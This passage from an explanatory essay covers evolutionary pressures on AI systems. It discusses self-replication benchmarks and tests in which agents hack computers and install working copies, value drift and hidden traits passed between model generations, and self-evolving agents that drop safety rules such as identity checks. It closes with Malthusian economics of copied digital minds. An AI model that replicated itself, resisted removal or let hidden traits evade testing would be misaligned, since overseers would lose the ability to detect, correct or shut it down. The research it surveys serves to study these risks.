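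Later systems extend the idea. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure of an agent's clade (the agent and its descendants). Harris's lineage exponent likewise measures a program by its descendants. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes another system, Hyperagents, in which agents can edit even the procedure they use to modify themselves.

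In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people chose the tests and wrote the rules for picking parents, which the agents couldn't change. This evolutionary search ended when the researchers stopped running it. A self-sustaining population would keep reproducing even if nobody wanted anything from it, as the programs in Thomas Ray's Tierra did within the memory he gave them. To do the same outside a sandbox, AI agents would have to find computers, install copies of themselves, and each leave more than one working copy, on average, before someone deleted them.

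### How close AI is to reproducing unsupervised

AISI's *RepliBench*, published in 2025, tests four abilities that an AI would need to replicate itself: obtaining model weights, acquiring money or computing power, installing a copy on a new computer, and keeping it running despite efforts to regain control. The best model had a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task families, and in nine when the tasks were at their hardest. This measure is generous, since a model that succeeds in only 7% of attempts would pass. *RepliBench* concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

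On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. AISI still thought real-world replication was unlikely to succeed, partly because the models struggled to install copies and keep them running. High scores on separate tasks can also overstate a model's ability to replicate. If each of the four abilities worked 60% of the time, independently of the others, all four would work together only 13% of the time.

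Other researchers have tested replication more directly. In *SOCK* (2025), eight models attempted replication tasks in a controlled command-line environment, succeeding in 26 of the 40 model-task combinations. Palisade Research gave agents a harder task in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), requiring them to break into another computer and leave a working copy there. Live Science reports in *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that success rates rose within a year from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's.

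The 33% figure excludes attempts that GPT-5.4 refused. With refusals included, the model succeeded in only 15% of attempts. Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model, failed mostly near the end. It gained full access to the target computer in 37 of 43 attempts and started a copy in 26, but only six of the copies responded.

It is also debatable whether the closed models reproduced, because they installed the weights of Qwen, an open-weight model, rather than their own, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. If the weights are the unit of selection, Claude reproduced Qwen rather than itself, though the prompt and agent software could still pass to the new computer. Qwen 3.6 copied itself in one test run, moving from the United States to Canada, Finland and India at about 50 minutes per successful hop.

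These tests measure whether an AI can replicate and provide little evidence about whether it would try to do so unasked. Palisade told the agents to copy themselves and gave them deliberately vulnerable targets. Outside experts told Live Science that moving such large files around a well-monitored network would attract attention, and that they worried more about criminals using the agents.

Smaller models would be easier to move. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, report experiments at Anthropic on cheap internet-connected devices such as television boxes. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the steps of self-replication but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole sequence in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match that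 ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so its developer can't prevent people from removing its refusals.

Zhou and Freeman estimate that such a population might take days to double. If it doubled every three days, one copy would become about a thousand in a month, but the population would shrink if people removed a little more than a fifth of the copies each day. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, calls the threat "less novel than it seems", and computer worms have spread without human help for decades. Unlike most worms, an AI replicator would be able to work out how to use an unfamiliar device.

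Even a self-sustaining population wouldn't necessarily evolve, because selection has no effect among identical copies. Fine-tuning could make the copies differ, but a television box probably couldn't fine-tune a large model. Variation would more likely come from agents that rewrote their own prompts and tools, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents rewrite their code. Selection could then act against refusals, since an agent that refused half of its opportunities to replicate would leave fewer copies than an otherwise identical agent that never refused. People supplied the goal of replication in Palisade's tests, but a population that varied in this way could become better at replicating without anyone giving it that goal.

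The table compares the four populations on the Lewontin conditions and on human control of copying, which separates domesticated AI from feral AI.

| Population | Variation | Heredity | Fitness differences | Human control of copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged models | Different parents and proportions | Children combine their parents' weights | Test scores in a search, or people's preferences | Yes. People choose the parents and decide what to keep |
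| Public fine-tunes | Plentiful, mostly deliberate and often in the same direction | Clear family resemblance in metadata | Some models have far more descendants, for reasons that are mostly unknown | Yes, but divided among thousands of people, and nobody can recall every copy |
| Self-modifying agents | Agents rewrite their own code | Children keep most of their parent's code | Scores on tests that people choose | Yes. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people set the rules and can stop the process |
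| Autonomous replicators | Little if copies are exact, more if agents rewrite their prompts and tools | Potentially almost perfect | Likely if variants differ in how well they copy themselves or avoid removal | Yes in tests, but not if they sustained themselves outside |

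## How values drift when each model trains on its predecessors

Values can drift even in a lineage that has no rivals, where selection has no variants to act on. Suppose the customer-service vendor has only one model and trains each new version on transcripts from the last. The new version learns from only a sample of the old one's behavior. It may never learn what the sample leaves out, and where the sample is ambiguous, its own biases determine what it learns. Its transcripts then pass these errors to the next version. If the errors are mostly in the same direction, they accumulate, even though no client preferred one version to another. In the Price equation, all of this change would be in the transmission term.

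Researchers who study how languages evolve call this process iterated learning. *Computational and Robotic Models of Early Language Development* (2019) quotes the standard definition, in which someone learns a behaviour by observing another person "who acquired that behavior in the same way". In 2007 Griffiths and Kalish proved that if every learner starts with the same prior (its leanings before it sees any data) and updates by Bayes' rule, the chain of learners ends up reflecting that prior, whatever the first learner was taught.

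Suppose the vendor's first version waits when a customer stops replying. Each later version starts with a 60% prior for closing the complaint and 40% for waiting, and its training transcripts correctly indicate its predecessor's habit 90% of the time. If each version adopts a habit with the probability given by Bayes' rule, the first successor has a 78% chance of waiting. The chance falls to 46% by the fifth successor and 41% by the tenth, close to the prior of 40%. If the transcripts were right 99% of the time, the tenth successor would still have a 79% chance of waiting, but the chance would eventually fall to 40%. Chazelle and Wang (2016) showed in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* that the original lesson can survive if each generation trains for slightly longer than the one before.

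Real models also learn from human writing and human feedback, so we can't use the theorem to predict what will happen to them. Experiments suggest that rare behaviour, existing biases and hidden traits fare quite differently.

### Losing what is rare

Suppose 1% of the vendor's transcripts show the model passing a distressed customer to a human, and each new version learns from 300 transcripts and reproduces whatever mix it sees. The first sample has a 5% chance of containing no such transcript. After ten generations, the behaviour has about a 60% chance of having disappeared, and once it has, this process cannot restore it. Many safety habits are easily lost in this way because they matter only in unusual conversations and so appear in few transcripts.

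In a 2024 *Nature* paper that made this problem famous, Shumailov and co-authors found that when models train repeatedly on their predecessors' outputs, rare content disappears first and the outputs become poorer and more alike. They called this model collapse. Gerstgrasser and co-authors replied the same year that collapse depends on discarding the old data, and can be avoided by adding each generation's outputs to the original human data.

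Suppose each model in a series has to learn what share of complaints deserve a refund, and each generation's sample adds an independent error. If each model learns only from the previous one's outputs, the errors accumulate, and the typical error after 50 generations is about seven times as large as after one. If each model learns from all the data so far, the typical error never exceeds 1.3 times the first, because each new batch is a smaller share of the data.

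Keeping the data is less effective against a consistent bias. Suppose every version's refund rate is half a percentage point lower than the rate in its training data. After 50 generations, the rate has fallen by 25 points if each version replaces the old data, and by 1.8 points if the vendor keeps everything. Even the smaller drop would keep growing, though ever more slowly.

Researchers still disagree about how serious model collapse is, partly because they mean different things by it. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites work that found eight definitions. In the paper's experiment, two mid-sized language models trained on their own text for ten generations. A measure of how systematically sentence structure followed meaning rose to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Training on only the 70% of passages that another model found most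 informative and coherent prevented the fall, but training on a random 70% did not. Selection can therefore counteract drift as well as cause it. The effects were surprisingly large and every prediction came true, so the result needs independent replication.

Selection can also remove variety that would have survived chance alone. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) models a company that filters its model's outputs, a public that chooses which of them to share, and a next model that trains on the result. If the company and the public have the same favourites, everything else disappears at an exponential rate. If their favourites don't overlap, the company's filter determines what survives, and the public can only choose within that set. The model assumes that tastes never change and that synthetic text eventually far outweighs the original data, so it describes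 an extreme case.

### Strengthening a bias

*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of whether small biases grow when language models pass text to one another. The researchers asked a model to rephrase, continue or take inspiration from a human-written text, then gave the result to a fresh copy of the model, and repeated this for 50 generations. They used 20 starting texts and checked how well the first text in a chain predicted the last. Where it predicted little, the chain had an attractor, a kind of text it drifted towards from almost any starting point. Attractors were stronger when the instructions were more open-ended, and stronger for toxicity than for length.

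In that experiment the text changed, but nobody retrained the models. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave a model one of seven traits, such as sycophancy, superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity, and then trained a series of models, each on its predecessor's outputs. (One of the traits, a mystical tone with much talk of spirals, resembles the personas that Lopez described.) Another model scored how strongly each generation showed the trait, from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted a rise of at least 15 points by the fourth round or later as amplification.

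When each new model was a fresh copy of the original trained to imitate its predecessor, traits mostly persisted or faded. They grew in only 12 of 270 trials that used free-form documents as training data. Growth was also rare with chat responses, and it was sensitive to small changes. In one case, instilling the trait with 26 examples instead of 24 made it fade rather than grow. Models whose traits did grow tended to become incoherent, and one ended up answering almost entirely in emojis.

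Traits grew much more reliably under direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one set of responses over another. Each model started from its predecessor's weights and learned to prefer the predecessor's responses to the original model's. Traits grew round after round, in some runs to an extreme, while the responses usually stayed readable. When Roe and colleagues instead started every round from the original model, the growth mostly stopped.

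These results fit the theory of iterated learning better than they may seem to. A chain of learners with the same prior drifts towards that prior, so a trait that researchers planted should fade unless the original model already tended towards it. But if each model continues from its predecessor's weights, the models no longer share a prior to return to, and each one starts with the drift of the one before it.

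The experiments were small, with twelve test questions per trait, but they suggest that repeatedly updating the same model on user ratings is the practice to worry about, because it resembles the preference experiment more than the imitation experiments. Roe and colleagues name sycophancy as a natural candidate for amplification, since users may consistently prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI's April 2025 update shows that even one round of training on user ratings can go wrong, although OpenAI noticed the problem and reversed the update.

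### Passing on a trait that the data doesn't show

Cloud et al. reported in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a model can pick up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. In one experiment, they told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a properly formatted list and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student became much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. They also found that misaligned behaviour could spread this way, and that code and written reasoning could carry traits too.

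van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the basic effect and tried it with politicians. A Qwen student trained on an ordinary teacher's numbers named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers. A student whose teacher had instructions to love him did so in about 78%. But the effect was weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Ministral, a European model. For a few animals it even went the wrong way, so that students of an elephant-loving teacher named elephants less often.

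Cloud and co-authors' explanation depends on the teacher and student sharing a base model. Whatever makes the teacher favour owls also slightly changes how it continues a list of numbers. If a student starts from the same weights and learns to match those numbers, it becomes more like the teacher in other ways too, including its preference for owls. In a model that started from different weights, the same numbers may have no connection with owls, and most of the original attempts to pass traits between different models failed.

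*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that a trait can pass from teacher to student without a shared base model, but that a shared base matters a great deal when the trait is passed through numbers. When teacher and student were the same small model, 97% of students favoured the teacher's animal more than any untreated student did, typically by 35 percentage points. When the two models had different initial weights and had seen their training data in a different order, 19% of students did, typically by less than one point.

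A shared base model gave no consistent advantage in another common kind of training, in which the student writes text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next word. Transfer is easier to explain here because the teacher's probabilities include those for animal names. In one version of the experiment, transfer fell sharply when the researchers left those probabilities out.

Subliminal learning may also depend on how people train the student. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found the effect in students trained with a small adapter, but not in students whose weights were all updated. Tang and colleagues did find it with all the weights updated, though only in a very small model. The system prompt mattered too. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student named wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training and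 in 13% with no system prompt, compared with 9% for the untrained model.

All of these experiments stopped after one generation. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) continued for ten, training a fresh copy of the same base model each time on numbers generated by the previous copy. The first teachers mentioned owls in every answer to questions about animals. The rate fell to 56% in the first generation of students and 21% in the tenth, while the base model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. After the first generation, the trait lost only about a tenth of its remaining strength each time. The study used just three chains of models, and the researchers picked two of them because their teachers produced plenty of usable numbers, so other chains might lose the trait sooner.

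When Vo and colleagues removed the system prompt, the tenth-generation students stopped mentioning owls. Their internal activity still differed from the base model's in the direction associated with liking owls. Adding that difference to the base model made it mention owls in 19% of answers, even without the system prompt. A developer who tested only the students' answers without the prompt would have concluded that the trait was gone.

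Hidden traits, such as an inherited preference, are also easy to miss because they needn't make a model worse at anything. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) contrasts them with model collapse, which users notice because the model writes badly.

### Agents that change themselves in use

An agent can also drift without anyone training a successor. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) calls agents "self-evolving" if they update their own memories, tools, routines or weights from experience. Suppose a customer-service agent waives an identity check for a man calling from hospital, which may be reasonable, and he leaves a glowing review. The agent saves a note that skipping the check leads to good reviews. A month later, it treats the note as a rule and skips the check for a caller trying to steal someone's account.

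*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reported drift of this kind in agents built on leading models. Some became less safe as they accumulated memories of their own work, and others wrote insecure tools and then reused them. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) reported that models that initially followed rules abandoned them when breaking them was repeatedly rewarded, and that successful violations spread among agents that could observe one another. This spread is selection by imitation. Something like selection also happens within a single agent, because it keeps the notes and routines that seemed to work.

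Such experiments show that drift can happen without an attacker, but they don't show that it is common, because experimenters who want to observe drift will naturally choose tasks that reward breaking a rule. Chen and colleagues, whose survey covers 683 papers, describe the repeated choice of locally successful updates as only "a possible mechanism" of drift from within. To find out how often drift happens, someone would have to follow ordinary agents through months of real work and compare them with copies whose memories had been frozen.

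### When AIs design their successors

In most of these experiments, people still chose the data, wrote the tests and decided when to stop. AI systems are taking over some of this work. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The figure doesn't measure Claude's influence over its successor's values, since a model could lead a lot of work on speed or cost without affecting those values.

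If that influence does grow, the share of each generation's training that still comes from outside the lineage will matter. In the refund example, suppose human decisions make up a fixed share of each version's training data and the rest comes from the previous version. The drift stops at half a percentage point if the human share is half, at 4.5 points if it is a tenth, and at about 25 points if it is a fiftieth. Cutting the human share from a half to a tenth reduces the human work by 80% but makes the total drift nine times as large. The calculation assumes that the human decisions are correct and that the model's bias stays the same, and neither is guaranteed.

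Drift would be harder to detect if AIs wrote the tests as well as the training data. A model that grants refunds slightly too rarely may not flag a successor that does the same. People make the same mistake when they train their replacements, but a company's human reviewers come from different families and schools, so they are less likely to share a bias than AI reviewers that may all come from one base model.

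### Whether developers can correct each generation

One strong reply is that developers can test every new model, compare it with its ancestors, and fix what they don't like or start again from an older model. The experiments also suggest some fairly easy precautions, such as keeping the original data, restarting from an original model and limiting how many rounds of preference training build on one another. Correction doesn't have to be perfect, as the earlier retraining example showed.

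Developers may be able to find traits they weren't looking for. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes training copies of a student on several data sets from the same teacher and comparing how their weights change. The changes that reflect each task vary between data sets, but the change that carries a hidden trait is nearly the same every time, so developers can separate the two.

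Developers can fail to correct drift if they compare each model only with the one before. Suppose the vendor's test can't detect a change smaller than two percentage points. A drift of half a point per generation would pass every comparison, even after refunds had fallen by 25 points. Comparing each model with the first version would reveal the drift after four generations.

A test can also measure the wrong thing. In Eicher's simulation model, when the correlation between test signal and true value is 0.8, about 10% of beliefs look good to the testers but do harm, even before any selection. Developers who correct only what the test flags would leave those beliefs in place. The owl experiment shows that a test can fail even when it measures the right trait, because a small difference between the test prompt and the prompt in use was enough to hide the trait.

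Fixing the model that developers tested may not fix its descendants. If the agent that skipped the identity check has shared its note with 500 others, some may have rewritten it as a general rule, and deleting the original won't remove those versions. Chen and colleagues found little evidence on whether developers can repair such descendants or whether repairs last once the agents resume learning.

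The people who judge the models may change as well. Roe and colleagues cite research suggesting that users' preferences drift towards what models already do. If customers get used to agents that rarely grant refunds, they may stop complaining, and the vendor's satisfaction scores could stay level while the agents get worse and customers expect less. The vendor could still detect the change by asking people who hadn't used the agents, if it could find any.

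## Population growth and subsistence income among digital minds

Cheap copying affects how many digital minds there are, and therefore how much each has to live on. A population is in Malthusian equilibrium when it has grown until income per individual only covers the cost of existing. The name comes from Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. When income rises above that level, more children survive and the same land has to feed more people, and when income falls below it, the population shrinks.

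Most people lived close to this equilibrium until a few centuries ago. According to *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a summary of a talk by the economist Anton Korinek, land was the bottleneck for most of history and workers were easy to replace. The Industrial Revolution reversed this. Output began to grow faster than population, and families in richer countries eventually had fewer children.

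The escape from subsistence income may be temporary. Bostrom (2009) gives the example of the Hutterites, a religious group in which the average woman had nine children. If all the children stayed and a generation took 25 years, such a group would double about every 12 years, while an economy growing at 3% a year takes 23 years to double. Bostrom thinks Malthus would eventually be right if today's conditions never changed. But many Hutterites leave. Conditions are also likely to change a great deal over the centuries such a group would need to fill the world, though minds that run as software could multiply much faster.

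### Hanson's copying argument

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson imagined that engineers would learn to scan a human brain and run it on a computer before anyone could build human-level AI. He called such a mind an upload, and later an em, short for emulation.

His example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The copy needs no childhood or law school, so it can start work immediately. She may well agree if she expects the copy to earn enough for a life worth living, even if it starts out in debt for its hardware. She and her copies can keep agreeing to new copies until the wage falls to the lowest she would accept. Even if only a few lawyers think this way, their copies would push wages down for everyone else, and a large share of contract lawyers could end up being copies of one person.

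Few people today would agree to work for bare subsistence, so copying might stop while wages were still well above the cost of hardware. Hanson expects selection to remove this limit, because uploads who refuse to make poorly paid copies would leave few successors, and lenders would look for capable people willing to work for very little. In a critique for Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan asks why most uploads wouldn't be copies of the most robot-like humans, workaholics with hardly any personal life. Caplan is objecting to Hanson's habit of predicting uploads' behaviour from ordinary human behaviour, but his point makes Hanson's prediction of low wages more plausible.

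Hanson developed the scenario in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, where ems work most of the time for near-subsistence wages. He told Gizmodo that an em's wage must fall to the cost of its hardware, plus its share of the cost of training, plus whatever it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job. If training a lawyer costs $1 million, each of 1,000 copies has to earn back $1,000, but each of a million copies only $1. The amount needed to attract two competitors could keep wages somewhat higher. According to a 2016 review of the book on the Bayesian Investor blog, Hanson seems to hint that wages would be 50% above subsistence rather than 1%.

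### How quickly the surplus could disappear

Suppose that income per mind starts at 1,000 times the cost of running one, total income doubles every year, and the population doubles every month. After m months, income per mind as a multiple of running cost is

1,000 × 2^(m/12) / 2^m

This falls to 1 in about 11 months. Starting richer makes little difference. If income began at a million times running cost, the surplus would last less than 22 months. Faster economic growth helps more. If total income doubled every two months, the original surplus would last about 20 months, and if it doubled every month, the surplus would never shrink.

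The economy might keep up with population growth for a while, because the new minds are also workers and can build more computers. But land and energy are harder to increase. According to Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, these will likely become the main constraints in the long run, when technological progress has slowed. Settling space would only delay the problem. A commenter in *Superintelligence 17*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, points out that the volume of space within reach can grow no faster than the cube of time. Between year 100 and year 200 of such an expansion, the volume would grow eightfold, or three doublings, while a population that doubled every year would double a hundred times.

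Hanson's conclusion therefore holds if copying is unrestricted, someone gains from each extra copy, and resources grow more slowly than copies can. It doesn't depend on the minds having once been human. That matters because he assumed uploads would come before AI, which now looks unlikely, since AI does a great deal of office work and nobody has uploaded a person. The lawyer in his example decides for herself whether to make a copy, but with AI, a company may make that decision.

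### What could stop the copying

An owner may stop making copies of an AI before their earnings fall to the cost of running them. Suppose a company owns the only AI that can do a certain job, and each copy costs $1,000 a year to run. With 1,000 copies, each earns $50,000 a year and the company makes a profit of $49 million. With 10,000 copies, each earns only $4,000 and the profit falls to $30 million, so the company stops before reaching that number. If a hundred companies own equally good AIs, each has a reason to add more copies, because most of the loss from lower prices falls on its rivals.

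Restricting copies in this way wouldn't make the minds richer, since the owner could keep the whole surplus and pay only their running costs. Minds that owned themselves could restrict copying for their own benefit, and Hanson suggests that some families of copies would decide together how many to make. Such an agreement would be fragile, because a single member could break it and flood the market with copies.

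Governments could also make the problem worse by accident. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider a basic income that goes to digital minds as well as humans. A country that paid each of its 50 million citizens $20,000 a year would spend $1 trillion. If a thousand digital minds then qualified and their number doubled every month, there would be about a billion of them after 20 months, and an equal share of the same budget would be about $910 a year. A human can't live on that, but a digital mind might, and could use anything left over to make more copies.

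One way to avoid this, according to the reading group's summary of *Superintelligence*, is for new minds to receive resources from their parents rather than from a common pool. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that the law could require anyone who creates a mind to post a bond large enough to meet its needs, or could limit the number of permits to create one. They think we would accept similar limits on human reproduction if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine.

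Suppose a mind costs $1,000 a year to run, investments return 5%, and the law requires creators to give each new mind an endowment of $40,000. The new mind has $2,000 a year before it does any work, and the population can't grow faster than creators can fund the endowments. The rule would have to stop creators from taking the endowment back or making it a loan. It would also need updating when returns change, since at 2% the same endowment would yield only $800. And employers could send their work to a country with no such rule, so it might have to apply everywhere.

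Even without such a rule, a digital mind that owned capital could live well above subsistence while wages were at that level. But the average mind could still be poor. A commenter in *Superintelligence 18*, from the same reading group, proposes giving each family of copies one vote and one basic income, and making it pay for its own members. Suppose a thousand families each have enough income to run 1,000 minds at subsistence. If 900 of them stay at ten members and the other 100 expand to 1,000 members each, nine families in ten are rich but 92% of minds live at subsistence. The rule protects families that choose to stay small, but it doesn't prevent a mostly poor population.

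### Whether such a world would be bad

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson tries to reassure readers about near-subsistence wages by pointing out that almost all animals and, until a few hundred years ago, almost all humans lived near subsistence. Caplan says this kind of reassurance backfires. Such lives weren't good just because they were normal, and many of them contained a great deal of hunger and disease.

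Hanson has better arguments. In the reading group's discussion, he says that ems might need to work long hours to survive, but would have no pain, hunger, cold or sickness unless they wanted them, and could live in surroundings we would consider luxurious. He also denies that being poor is like being a slave. An em that makes many copies has chosen many poorer lives over one richer life, much as parents accept the expense of children. He advises people who dislike the prospect to consider such a world from its inhabitants' point of view before rejecting it.

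Part of the dispute is about population ethics. Suppose the same resources could support either a million minds at subsistence or 1,000 minds with a thousand times as much each. Suppose also that a poor life is worth 1 and a rich one 50, because extra resources have diminishing returns. The crowded world has 20 times as much total welfare, but the average life in it is a fiftieth as good. Someone who cares about the total will prefer it. The philosopher Derek Parfit called a similar result the "repugnant conclusion", because it implies that a vast population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives.

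The calculation also assumes that poor lives are good. If each were worth −1, the crowded world would be a disaster on the same total view that had favoured it. The minds' consent to being copied is weak evidence that their lives are good, because on Hanson's account selection favours those who value life even when it is hard. A population selected for agreeing to be copied will mostly agree, whatever its lives are like. Hanson could reply that evolution also gave humans a strong wish to live, and we don't usually take that as a reason to doubt that our lives are worth living. That is fair, but it leaves us with little evidence about whether life is good for minds very different from ours.

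Income may be a poor guide to digital minds' welfare. Shulman and Bostrom argue that engineers could design minds that get far more well-being than humans do from the same resources. They also warn that economic pressure could cause frequent deletion of "obsolete" minds, so that most would have very short lives despite being able to live for a long time. Hanson thinks selection would favour brain emulations that see deletion as little worse than forgetting a party. Competition might also remove leisure or experience itself.

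In *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*, Hanson objects to people who see little value in Malthusian minds and want strong limits on reproduction. He thinks tightly controlling digital minds to keep them serving humans and sharing human culture looks a lot like slavery. This is a serious objection to owning minds or dictating their values, but it is less convincing against an endowment rule, which would let minds live as they liked and only require whoever creates a new mind to provide for it.

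### What would happen to human income

Humans would find it hard to live on wages in this world. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, treats humans and machines alike, as populations that supply labour and use resources to maintain and multiply themselves. In his simplest example, total output is

Y = T^α (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1−α)

where T is a resource in fixed supply, such as land or energy, L_h and L_m are the numbers of humans and machines, A_h and A_m are their productivities, and α is the share of output that goes to the owners of T. Machines multiply until each earns only its running cost. A human who does a tenth of a machine's work then earns a tenth of that cost. If the machine costs $5,000 a year to run, the human's wage is $500.

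This argument assumes that machines can replace humans at everything. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) shows that wages could rise forever if there are always enough tasks too complex to automate, but that they collapse if machines can eventually do every task. Tyler Cowen, as quoted by the reading group, expects rich people to go on employing others as coaches, companions and therapists, which would keep some wages high as long as there are rich people who prefer humans.

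People who own capital, such as land, can become richer even if their wages collapse. Suppose land's share of output, α, is 0.3 and 100 people own all the land. Before machines arrive, output is 100, and these people receive 30 in rent and 70 in wages. Machines then raise output to 100,000. The people's wages nearly disappear, but their rent rises to 30,000, so they are about 300 times as rich. If they had kept only 1% of the land, they would still be about three times as rich, but with 0.1% they would have less than a third of their old income.

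Those figures overstate how safe the people with 1% are, because the example has only one kind of good. The rent on each field has risen a thousandfold. If feeding 100 people takes 5% of the land, renting that land costs 1,500, but the people who own 1% have an income of only about 300. They could go hungry even though they are richer than before in everything except food. People who own the fields that feed them don't have this problem.

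Korinek finds that when there are several kinds of goods and machines keep getting more productive, human wages and the human population both fall towards zero, except in three cases. Humans survive if machines never acquire property, have no use for the resources that humans need, or need something that only human labour can provide.

Hanson and Bostrom disagree about how well human owners would do. Hanson thinks that people with varied investments, including shares in firms that lend to uploads, could stop working and keep getting richer. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes a possible world in which most humans are "idle rentiers" who live meagrely on savings or state subsidies and can't afford the advanced medicine available. The reading group's organiser doubts this, and thinks humans with some capital would do well unless they lost it to theft or trickery, or had too many children.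 Bostrom's picture seems most likely for people who begin with no capital. Taxes could help them, and Hanson would rather tax uploads than ban them, though he notes that if each copy is counted separately, such a tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich.

One historical comparison is with horses, whose numbers in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s, according to a review of *Superintelligence* on Fourmilab. But horses owned nothing, so they had no income once their work lost its value. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) compares humans to the landed aristocracy, which owned nearly all the capital before the Industrial Revolution and still lost its dominance within a century or two. The aristocracy's decline is good evidence that owners can lose power without a violent upheaval. It is weaker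 evidence that they would become destitute, since many aristocrats stayed rich. But aristocrats didn't have to compete with beings that could live on much less.

Humans might need only a tiny share of a very large economy. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which digital minds get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. If the economy became a million times as large as today's, the human share would be 100 times today's entire output. This arrangement would be hard to maintain once digital minds held most of the votes, so Shulman and Bostrom propose creating a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold it. If paying the human share slowed those minds' growth by 0.01% per generation, minds that refused to pay would take about 6,900 generations to double in number relative to those that paid, or almost 580 years at one generation a month. A change in the law could end the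 payments much sooner.

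## Long-run selection for patience and expansion

Minds that refused to give humans their 0.01% would gain on the others very slowly, but selection might continue for billions of years. Some writers argue that over such periods the agents that come to dominate will be those that save, those that spread, or those that want unlimited resources. These are separate claims. A foundation that invests for 500 years to build one cathedral is patient but has a modest goal, while a gambler may want unlimited money and never save any. The theoretical case is strongest for saving and weakest for unlimited wants.

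### Markets that favour savers

In *Market Competition and Selection* (2007), the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley summarise their first results, from 1992, on whether markets shift wealth towards people who make good decisions. Traders in their 1992 model consume part of their wealth each period and bet the rest on what will happen next. If one trader saves at least as large a fraction as anyone else and divides her bets according to the true probabilities, she eventually owns everything, unless someone else does equally well.

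Suppose two agents start with equal wealth and earn the same return, but one saves 99% of its wealth each period and the other saves 95%. After t periods, the less patient agent's share of their combined wealth is

0.95^t / (0.95^t + 0.99^t)

The less patient agent's share of total wealth falls to 11% after 50 periods and 1% after about 111. It loses influence relative to the other agent, but it need not become poor. If both earn 10% a period, it is more than 130 times as rich after 111 periods as it was at the start.

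Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich*, let traders choose how much to save. They assumed complete markets, in which people can insure against or bet on every possible event. Whether a trader survives then depends only on her beliefs and her discount factor, which is the weight she gives to the next period relative to this one. In the simplest case, where the probabilities never change, the eventual winner is the trader with the highest value of

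ln β − D

where β is her discount factor and D measures how far her beliefs are from the true probabilities. Suppose a patient trader (β = 0.99) and an impatient one (β = 0.95) bet on a fair coin, and only the impatient one knows that it is fair. If the patient trader thinks heads comes up 64% of the time, her mistake cancels almost all of her advantage. If she thinks it comes up 70% of the time, the impatient trader ends up with everything.

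The formula has no term for what traders want the money for, so a trader saving for an orphanage does exactly as well as an equally patient and equally well-informed trader saving for a private army.

But the result depends on strong conditions: traders live forever, total wealth is bounded, and markets are complete. Software could meet the first condition better than people do, but real markets are incomplete, and in incomplete markets accurate beliefs may not be enough. If over-optimistic traders bid up the price of an asset, a well-informed trader may sensibly decide to save less and consume more now, and she can then lose her share of the wealth to them.

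Firms face a similar problem when they pay their owners. In *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008), Blume and Easley describe a model by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner in which firms that maximise the expected value of their dividends almost surely go bankrupt eventually, because they pay out too much to survive a long run of bad luck. Firms that pay out less have a chance of lasting forever. Dividends serve a firm's owners, so in this model serving people makes a firm less likely to survive, even when it has no rival that cheats.

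Blume and Easley warn that their models are not biological, since nobody in them reproduces and wealth only changes hands. The anthropologist Alan Rogers applied natural selection to human patience in a 1994 paper. He reasoned that a child carries only half of a parent's genes, so a benefit to the child a generation from now counts for half as much as the same benefit to the parent today. With generations of about 30 years, this implies a discount rate of a little over 2% a year. An AI whose successors are exact copies would not have this reason to discount the future, so selection among copies might favour more patience than human evolution did.

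### A race for unclaimed stars

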